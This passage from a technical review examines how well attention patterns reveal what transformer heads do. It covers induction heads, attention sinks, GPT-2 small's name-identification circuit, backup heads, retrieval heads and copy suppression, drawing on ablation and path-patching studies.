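Without such a check, a head with the same attention pattern could be suppressing the token it attends to instead of copying it. Most of the top-scoring heads in Şahin and colleagues' modified model did suppress that token. A head may also copy properties of a word rather than the word itself. Elhage and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. If such a head attended to "sisters", it might raise the probability of "they" but not of "sisters". Elhage and colleagues also found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues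 in W_O W_V. These heads may be deleting information from the stream, which you couldn't tell from their attention patterns.

### Attention that moves almost nothing

Induction heads usually attend to the first token when they find no match, which is why Scherlis's idealised pattern included attention to that token. Researchers call a position an attention sink when it attracts a large share of attention from many other positions.

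Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this behaviour in a model with one attention head and one MLP layer. In most of their training text, the probabilities for each character depended only on the character before it, but after any of three trigger characters, the next character repeated the one before the trigger. At a trigger, the trained head attended to the character it had to copy. Everywhere else it attended mostly to the start token, which had the smallest value vector. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. They also found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles, so its attention pattern on one kind of text would be a poor guide to what it does on the other.

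*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing. According to its main theorem, a one-layer model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token wherever there is no trigger. This seems to be because the attention weights must sum to one. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights total less than one. This change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

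If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

output ≈ (1 − A₀) · Σ over the other positions j of [ A(j) / (1 − A₀) ] · W_O v(j)

where A₀ is the weight on the first token, A(j) is the weight on position j, and v(j) is the value vector there. The weights in square brackets sum to one, so 1 − A₀ sets the size of the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats attention to the first token as an implicit gate. When an induction head finds a match and its weight on the first token falls from 0.99 to 0.10, the gate opens from 0.01 to 0.90. A head like this is easy to interpret because it is either copying from its target or doing almost nothing.

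Raw attention weights don't show this difference. A better measure multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that the head would write from that position. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) applied this measure to BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions. Many of BERT's heads attend strongly to the separator tokens that mark the ends of passages, yet earlier work had found that changing these weights did not affect the model's predictions. The new measure explained why, because the largest weights on separators tended to fall on the shortest vectors (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.06. BERT's vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, although it attended to both about equally.

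A token's share of a head's attention can differ widely from its share of the head's output. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 1, and 10% on its target, whose value vector has length 10. If W_O leaves lengths unchanged, the first token contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the target contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. The first token gets nine times as much attention as the target but accounts for only 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the head's output.

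These lengths are realistic. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. The table repeats the calculation across this range, again with 90% of the attention on the first token.

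| First token's value length, relative to the target's | First token's share of what the head writes |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 31% |

The shares compare only the lengths of the contributions, but the contributions can partly cancel when the head adds them. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's value vector tends to point slightly away from the others, so it is not a perfect null. When they grouped heads by which position usually contributed most after this weighting, the first-token group was the largest in some models. A short value vector therefore doesn't guarantee that a heavily attended sink contributes little.

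This hardly affects the prefix-matching score on repeated random text, because a head that scores 0.9 has only 10% of its attention left for everything else. On ordinary text, where matches are less common, raw weights could make attending to the first token look like an induction head's main function. They could also make a 10% weight on the target look negligible when the target supplies most of the head's output.

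Heavy attention to a sink is also an unreliable sign that a head is doing nothing. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, and they measured how many heads they could remove this way while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original. On average, they could remove 4.6% of heads when they selected them by attention to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other measures. In one version of OLMo-2, they could remove 1.5% and 19.5%. Part of the gap may come from choosing the best of 11 alternatives for each model. But one simple alternative, the average size of a head's output relative to others in its layer, ranked among the top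 three measures for 13 of the 14 models.

Some sinks do contribute something. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that sinks with similar attention patterns in vision transformers can have very different effects. Some had very short value vectors, and setting these to zero changed little. Others added nearly the same vector at every position, which the paper calls broadcasting. Their value vectors were of normal length, and setting these vectors to zero substantially changed the model's final representation of the image. *BOS Summary* (2026), in a review of work on models that combine images and text, also cites an analysis arguing that the sink carries global information that affects the output.

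The output of the broadcasting sinks was largely constant. Fesser and colleagues found that replacing a sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with one from an ordinary position. In a language model that reads from left to right, nothing comes before a fixed start token, so its residual stream is exactly the same in every text and can't carry information about what follows. But a head could still use the token to write a constant vector, so zero ablation might exaggerate how much information the head contributes.

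The most direct check is to set the value vector at the sink to zero and leave the attention pattern unchanged. For sinks with very short value vectors, Fesser and colleagues found that blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive than zeroing its value, because the head then had to attend to positions with ordinary values.

### Why ablation effects are harder to predict

Researchers may correctly identify what a head does but not be able to say how much worse the model would perform without it. The copying score is most informative when little of a head's influence passes through later layers, as in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, where the induction heads were in the last layer. The score may greatly understate the importance of their translation head, which was in an early layer of a much deeper model. Previous-token heads are a more extreme case, since Singh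 and colleagues' ablations showed that these heads mattered almost entirely by changing where later heads attended.

The ablation also needs to measure the behaviour that the score tests. Wang's experiments used repeated random text for both. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot learning instead, and found that function vector heads mattered much more in larger models. The score doesn't test few-shot learning, so their result doesn't show that the attention pattern was misleading.

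Even a small change in what an experiment compares can determine whether a head seems to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The organization estimates that 20-", which the model usually completes with a second number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, but giving the head a prompt with a different first number left the probability at 88.0%. The researchers suggest that this head helps the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. If so, the head affects whether the model predicts a number at all, but a comparison between two numbers would not detect that effect.

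The last condition, that few other heads can do the same job, depends entirely on the rest of the model. This probably explains why Wang's top five heads mattered so much more in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium. Where other heads can take over, a researcher who removes one head and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Inspecting the weights can mislead in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for a certain pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only one second-layer head at a time.

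### Is the agreement circular?

One objection to treating induction heads as a success for attention patterns is that Olsson and colleagues define them by the two behaviours that the scores measure. By definition, then, every induction head both has the expected pattern and copies. The apparent agreement between attention and function might come more from the definition than from attention.

But the definition does not guarantee that any such heads exist, or that a head with a strong attention pattern will also copy. Tom Lieberum looked for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had trained, and found heads that appeared to meet both parts of the definition. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, he reported that when a long paragraph was repeated, virtually every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

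The definition also doesn't involve a head's weights. But the weights of every induction head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model favoured both matching and copying, and the scores in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models agreed well with measures calculated from the weights.

The ablations are even more independent, because they measure what happens without the head. A head could attend to the right token and promote it, yet make no difference because other heads duplicated or cancelled its output. But removing induction heads from the small attention-only models greatly reduced in-context learning on ordinary text. Wang's test used the same kind of text as the score, but it selected heads only by where they attended, which did not guarantee that their output would be useful.

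These tests could have failed, and similar tests sometimes did. In Saldaña Ulloa's experiment, GPT-2 small copied slightly better without its highest-scoring head. In causal scrubbing, the textbook account of induction recovered only 35% of the loss, even though the heads had the expected attention patterns. These results suggest that the agreement is not merely a matter of definition.

Part of the objection still holds, because selecting heads by their attention patterns excludes many of the cases where attention would mislead. Geerts and colleagues found that the most important second-layer head in their model had low induction strength. In OLMoE, a head still mattered for induction after losing its induction pattern. In Fedorchenko and Alumäe's speech recognisers, more than half of the heads that mattered most did not have top scores. The evidence therefore suggests that a head with a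 strong induction pattern probably takes part in copying, but it does not show that most heads involved in copying have such a pattern. It is even weaker evidence of how often attention patterns reveal what other heads do.

The weight-based checks are also strongest for small models without MLP layers. Elhelo and Geva extended the test for copying to Llama-3.1 8B, where the weights predicted the heads' actual output fairly well. The weights provide less evidence about how induction heads in models that size find their targets, so claims about these heads depend more on their behaviour and on ablations.

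The six conditions are open to a related criticism because they come from looking back at a case that mostly worked. They might describe features specific to induction heads instead of what makes attention patterns informative. To find out, researchers need to apply the conditions to heads that do something else.

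## Other heads in GPT-2's circuit for supplying the right name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by a team from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads, sorted into seven types. Later papers have re-examined several parts of the circuit. The team intervened on the heads as well as displaying their attention patterns, which makes it possible to try the six conditions on heads that do something other than induction.

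### The task and the measure

Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of their names. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. The team generated sentences from 15 templates, using English first names that are single tokens, and measured

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 sentences, the average was 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times as much probability as the wrong one. It ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences. The right name's average probability was only 49% because other words can also come next, but the measure compares only the two names.

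The team removed heads by mean ablation, averaging over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Ann and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This average preserves grammatical information but not the repetition of a name. An average over the original sentences would have kept the repetition, because they all repeat a name.

### Working backwards from the output

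The team found most of the circuit by path patching, using outputs from the three-name sentences and only routes that bypass other heads. They started at the logits and moved backwards:

1. Heads that directly affect the logits turned out to be name movers and negative name movers.
2. Heads that affect the name movers' queries are subject-inhibition heads.
3. Heads that affect the subject-inhibition heads' values are duplicate-token heads and induction heads.
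4. Heads that affect the induction heads' keys are previous-token heads.

The table gives each type's usual attention pattern in the example sentence.

| Type | Heads | Attends from | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Subject-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
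| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

Unlike most researchers who study induction heads, the team selected heads by their effects and then looked at their attention patterns. The circuit can therefore include heads whose attention patterns would not have stood out.

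### Name movers and negative name movers

On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it writes in the direction of that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). To test whether these heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. As their attention patterns suggest, these heads promote the name they attend to, such as "Mary".

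The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name, but patching them raised the logit difference, so their normal effect is to lower it. When the team reversed the sign of these heads' OV circuits, the heads passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Someone who looked only at attention would mistake them for ordinary name movers, but checking the OV circuit is enough to correct the mistake, as it would be for an induction head that suppresses its target. The team speculated that negative name movers make the model less confident and so reduce the loss when it is wrong.

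The team also ran a reduced version of the model, in which all heads outside the circuit wrote only their average output. The logit difference was then 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7 and 4.07 without either. With one of these negative heads already removed, removing the other raised the logit difference by 0.80 or 0.94, depending on the order. The effect of removing just one is less clear, because the paper implies a logit difference of 3.10 for the intact circuit in one place and gives 2.62 in another.

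### Subject-inhibition heads

A name mover could copy "John" as easily as "Mary", so something must direct its attention to "Mary". Using path patching, the team found four heads that affect the name movers' queries. When the team patched the paths from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

On average, these four heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They suppress "John", although their attention pattern alone might suggest that they promote it. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied the copying test to these heads, which scored 0%, while name mover 9.9 scored 100%. Checking what the heads write in this way rules out copying but doesn't show what they do instead, because their main effect is on where another head attends.

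*Interpretability in the Wild* tests the hypothesis that the heads send two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. To separate them, the paper inserts the heads' outputs from altered sentences into runs on the original ones. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name but reverses the position signal. Replacing both names with random ones while keeping their arrangement makes the name signal irrelevant but leaves the position signal intact. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

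| Repeated name in the signal | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while switching the name signal from one person to the other lowered it by about 2. The two effects are nearly additive. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference, where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The position signal also seems to be relative, because lengthening the beginning of the sentence while keeping the same distance between the two "Johns" left the logit difference at 3.57.

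The stronger signal therefore concerns the position of the *first* "John", although the heads attend to the second. They must be reading information that earlier heads wrote at the second "John", an example of V-composition. Their attention pattern shows where they read the signal, but not what information it carries about the rest of the sentence.

Merullo and colleagues found part of this signal in the weights. The composition score for two whole heads was too noisy to be useful in GPT-2, so they used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each writing along one direction. In each subject-inhibition head, one or two parts matched the QK circuit of name mover 9.9 far better than the rest. The best-matching part of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head.

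They then measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-matching part of a single head usually reduced this gap by 7–14%, though the effect was small for head 7.3. Keeping only the best-matching part of each head left about 0.3 of the 0.7 gap. Keeping only the part that each head writes most strongly left just 0.04, so how strongly a head writes a part was a poor guide to whether that part carried the signal.

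Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's whole output with a vector along one of these directions. Scaling the vector one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made the name mover avoid the second, whatever the sentence. The signal therefore points to a position. When they transferred the signal between closely matched sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

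On ordinary web text, the subject-inhibition heads often attend from a comma in a list to the items already mentioned, which fits a general role in preventing repetition. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one, leaving the model to supply the missing object. With three objects, GPT-2 small was right 64% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86% when they set the signal by hand to match the position of the right answer.

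### Duplicate-token and induction heads

Two groups of heads write the position signal that the subject-inhibition heads read. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", using the output of the previous-token heads.

The attention patterns identify both groups correctly. On repeated random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three that attend most to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five with the highest prefix-matching scores. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also copy, since they are among the 20 heads that contribute most to predicting the next random token. The previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, have the two highest scores for attending to the previous token.

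At the second "John", the induction head may raise the logit of "went", as the usual account of induction heads predicts, but that account doesn't explain the head's role here. Raising "went" cannot directly help the model predict "Mary", because a head writes only at the position it attends from and the model makes that prediction four tokens later. The head's output at "John" can affect the prediction only if a later head attends there and carries the information forward.

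*Interpretability in the Wild* tested what information the later heads use by patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the subject-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The two groups therefore contribute a position rather than the identity of a token to copy. The name signal may come from the second "John" itself, which the subject-inhibition heads attend to directly.

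These indirect effects are large. In the reduced version of the model, the logit difference fell to 0.97 without the four induction heads, 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads and 1.31 without the two previous-token heads. With head 5.5 as the only induction head, the difference was 2.12. Copying scores would not have predicted these effects, because they measure direct effects on a different prediction.

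The team also looked for the position-based route to induction that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. For these sentences, they found heads that act through the induction heads' keys, but none with a significant effect through the queries. So the induction heads seem to find "went" by K-composition, even though later heads use their output as a pointer.

Some heads in these groups are harder to classify. Head 5.8 gives "went" more attention than any other token except the first in the text, but the weight is below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the first "John". Head 0.10 attends to earlier copies of names but does not stand out on random tokens. The team called these three heads "fuzzy" and included them because they affect the subject-inhibition heads' keys. The team also did not work out how an induction head's output comes to represent a position, or check in the weights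 that the duplicate-token heads copy a position.

### Backup name movers

When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had larger direct effects on the logits. The team labelled eight of them backup name movers, using a 2% effect as the cut-off. The effects of the negative name movers also became less negative, and that of head 10.7 even switched to favouring the right name.

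Four of the backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and write much like name movers even in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", though the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as suppressing it. Reading attention patterns would therefore have identified about half of the backups as heads that can supply the right name, but would not have shown that they contribute little while the main name movers are working.

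Removing heads one after another also gives confusing results. In the reduced version of the model, removing head 9.9 and then head 10.0 lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26 and then to 1.91. Removing head 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11. Someone who measured only the last step would conclude that head 9.6 works against the right answer.

The team suggested that the backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation, in which many of the later heads do not switch on at all. Instead of removing the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they varied it gradually. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal from the same sentence with the two names exchanged, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither name. They then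 measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer and fitted a line:

contribution = a + γ · dose

With invented values of a = 0.20 and γ = −0.13, a head would contribute 0.07 normally and 0.20 once the name movers' signal was removed. An ablation compares only these two states, so the head would look like a backup that had just been activated. Intermediate doses would show that the head had been responding to the signal all along, contributing less as the signal grew stronger.

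Ten of the heads that Ahmad and colleagues studied come after layer 9, where the intervention can affect them. Seven fitted the line, all with a negative γ. Head 10.7 had by far the largest, at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13. Much of the apparent repair is therefore existing opposition becoming weaker. Head 11.10 did not fit at first because it responds to the name movers largely through 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 was also linear.

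This does not explain every backup head. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded to the dose, although they are among the four that most resemble name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of a name mover, because no name mover is in an earlier layer. If their direct effects grew after the ablation, the cause must be the rescaling step before the logits or a change in later MLP layers. The count of seven depends on how the researchers measured contributions. Under another convention, all ten heads met the criteria, but the line predicted results at untested doses less well. The experiment covers one task in a small model, and Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out heads elsewhere that really switch on.

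Ahmad and colleagues also found that the strength of each head's response was strongly related to how well its *query* weights read what the name movers write (rank correlation 0.82 across the ten heads), but not to its key or value weights. The name movers thus seem to affect later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend. This is a second role for heads whose attention patterns and outputs suggest that they only copy a name.

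### How complete the circuit is

The 26 heads, each working at its own position in the sentence, reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is weaker evidence for the circuit than it seems, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came closer to the full model. Its logit difference was within 0.10 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26 heads. The two omissions probably cancel, since leaving out the backups lowers the logit difference and leaving out the negative heads raises it.

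The team therefore used a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. The 26-head circuit still agreed with the model when the team removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But a search for the worst cases found combinations whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. One such combination was heads 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11. Because these combinations mix several types of head, they give little indication of what the circuit is missing.

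The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of these later layers changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead produced this mistake only 0.4% of the time. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

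Whether a good circuit should include the negative heads depends on the measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made the task one of four in a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, and replaced the usual measure of agreement with two. The first rewards finding components that help the model reach the right answer. The second rewards matching the model's actual behaviour, so it also counts components that work against the right answer. A method could do well on the first measure by omitting head 10.7, but would lose credit for this on the second.

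He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested how few heads can carry the answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with outputs from another sentence and counted how often the model's answer changed accordingly. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and no single head or pair among all 144 was enough. The other 23 heads in the 2022 circuit may still matter, because three heads can determine which name the model picks while depending on earlier heads for the signal and on later ones to act on it.

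### The circuit in other models

He and colleagues ran the same search on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained identically to one another except for their random starting points. All six models were 98.9–99.8% accurate, but each of the five needed only two heads. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed three, and in one model the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Models with the same architecture and similar behaviour can therefore depend on different numbers of heads.

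Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the general method was more stable than the individual heads. They followed Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the task or shortly before. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task. A head identified as a name mover at one point in training may therefore not be one later.

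The sequence of steps stayed much the same. Tigges and colleagues calculated what share of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. Name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens they attend to, accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the logits. At the two earlier steps, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50%. The circuit varied somewhat between models. In Pythia-160m, for example, it had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads instead. Merullo and colleagues found a subject-inhibition head in that model, 6.6, that acts on a name mover mainly through one part of its OV matrix.

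The location of the signal also varies between models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that carries the answer at the second occurrence of the repeated name, and another at the end of the sentence. It then removes one or both sets and scores how well each model still tells the names apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the set at the repeated name reduced the score to 0.52, as expected if the circuit detects repetition there and passes the result on. In five other models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, the score stayed between 0.76 and 0.88 after the same removal and fell to 0.55 or below only after both sets were removed. Removing a larger set of directions at the repeated name was enough in some of these models, but not in GPT-2 large or Llama-3.1.

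Heads that suppress names lower the logit of the right name in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help with the task. Both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the one that has appeared more often, which is the wrong answer. Whether such a head helps or hurts therefore depends on what the model is already about to predict, which the head's attention pattern does not show.

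## Retrieval, copy-suppression and successor heads

Researchers have also studied three kinds of head outside single-task circuits. Retrieval heads, the most similar to induction heads, copy facts out of long texts. Copy-suppression heads attend to tokens that an induction head might copy, but lower those tokens' logits. Successor heads attend to an item in a sequence, such as "Monday", and promote the next one, "Tuesday".

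### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long text. They hid a short sentence, the needle, in unrelated text and asked the model a question about it. In one example, the needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

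As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on a position in the needle and the token there is the one the model is generating. The score is then

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all tokens in the needle

A head that does this for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1, which about 3–6% of heads passed. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero.

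The score depends on where a head attends and which token the whole model generates, so it doesn't isolate what the head itself writes. A head that attended to the right token but lowered its logit would score as well as one that raised it, provided other heads outweighed its effect. An induction head could also score well, because once the model has written "Dolores", the induction rule is enough to find "Park". Only the start of the answer requires a search guided by the question.

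To test whether the heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked them in order of score and ran the needle test with new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking other heads at random lowered scores much less. At first the models left out parts of the needle, and as more heads were masked they increasingly invented answers. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, as induction heads do when they find no match.

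The effect of masking retrieval heads on other tasks depended on whether the model had to consult the text. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking them lowered performance on questions about news articles by up to 23.1%. It also lowered performance on reasoning problems when the model worked through them step by step, but made little difference when the model answered immediately.

Later experiments support the causal claim in other settings. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), masking five or ten top-scoring heads removed much of the benefit that AI agents gained from records of earlier attempts, while masking random heads had little effect. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) chose heads for finding the next item in a long text and tested them on separate inputs. Removing them did more harm than removing the same number of other heads from the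 same layers.

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested the role of the attention pattern more directly, using a form of attention knockout in a model that processes both text and images. The knockout stopped 58 retrieval heads from carrying information from the relevant passage or image to the question and answer, but left the rest of their computation unchanged. Accuracy fell to 21% for text and to zero for images.

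### Different heads for different tokens

A score averaged over many texts can miss heads that matter only occasionally. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once.

Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with the 20 highest-ranked heads overall. The average similarity was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical sets. The mismatch is smaller than it seems, because 13 heads can score at most 0.65 against a list of 20. A score of 0.35 would mean that eight or nine of the 13 were on the list.

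They then ran the model normally at each step, masked the heads that had met the criterion, and generated the token again. This did far more damage than masking a similar number of top-ranked or random heads. Some top-ranked heads became active in response but could not make up for the loss. The comparison favours the step-by-step method, since that method uses the model's normal answer to choose which heads to mask, but it still shows that a fixed ranking leaves out heads that matter for particular tokens.

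### Answers that do not appear in the text

Wu and colleagues' score also misses heads that help a model infer an answer instead of repeating one. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) drops the copying requirement. Its score, as *DySCO* (2026) states it, adds up all the attention from the question to the relevant document:

query-focused score = Σ A(i, j), summed over i in the question and j in the relevant document

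This can find heads that respond to meaning, but it still does not measure what they write. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, added that step. For each position j, they calculated how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer token y:

contribution(j) = A(i, j) · u(y)ᵀ W_O v(j)

Here v(j) is the value vector at position j, and u(y) is the unembedding row for y. A head's score is its contribution from the needle minus its contribution from an average stretch of other text of the same length. In the paper's illustration, the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit.

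Gema and colleagues tested this on 800 questions that require understanding the needle. They ablated each head by replacing its query with an average one, so the head could no longer search for anything specific to the question. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's answers agreed with the correct ones with 50 heads ablated. The intact model scored 0.401.

| Basis for choosing the heads | Agreement after ablation |
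|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' score, literal needles | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, needles that require inference | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| The same comparison, including what the head writes | 0.000 |

Random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Much of the improvement came from counting attention differently, without any information about what the heads write. Adding that information clearly helped in three of the six models and made little difference in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than heads chosen using both. Attention can therefore be a good guide to these heads, provided the method for choosing them does not require the attended token to be the answer.

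One objection is that removing heads chosen for promoting the answer is bound to make the answer less likely. Gema and colleagues responded by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as promoting the answer from other parts of the text, and this did no harm. The check is imperfect, because a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle also gets a negative score. More reassuringly, ablating the highest-scoring heads left factual recall and arithmetic nearly unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, it also reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. But across six models and two such tests, these heads were the most damaging ones to ablate in only six of 12 cases.

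The score is also better at finding a group of heads than at ranking its members. In Qwen3-8B, only two of its top ten heads were also in the top ten by activation patching. *HydraHead* (2026) ranks heads by causal importance instead. In Qwen3-1.7B, it found ten layers that each contained both a head critical for retrieval and several that the model could do without.

### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the right name in sentences about Mary and John. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text and found that this was one case of a more general function:

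1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Head 10.7's query depends on what the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head's query depends mainly on the current token and those just before it. On repeated random text, both heads can attend to the same position, because induction heads have already made the model predict the token there. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern could therefore mistake head 10.7 for an induction head, although it opposes induction more strongly than any other head in the model. The suppressing heads with high prefix-matching scores in Şahin and colleagues' models may work the same way.

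When a prompt contains a false statement, certain heads help the model give the true answer. Some researchers concluded that these heads suppress false statements, but *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that head 10.7 may suppress copying more generally. If so, such heads should also suppress true statements in the prompt.

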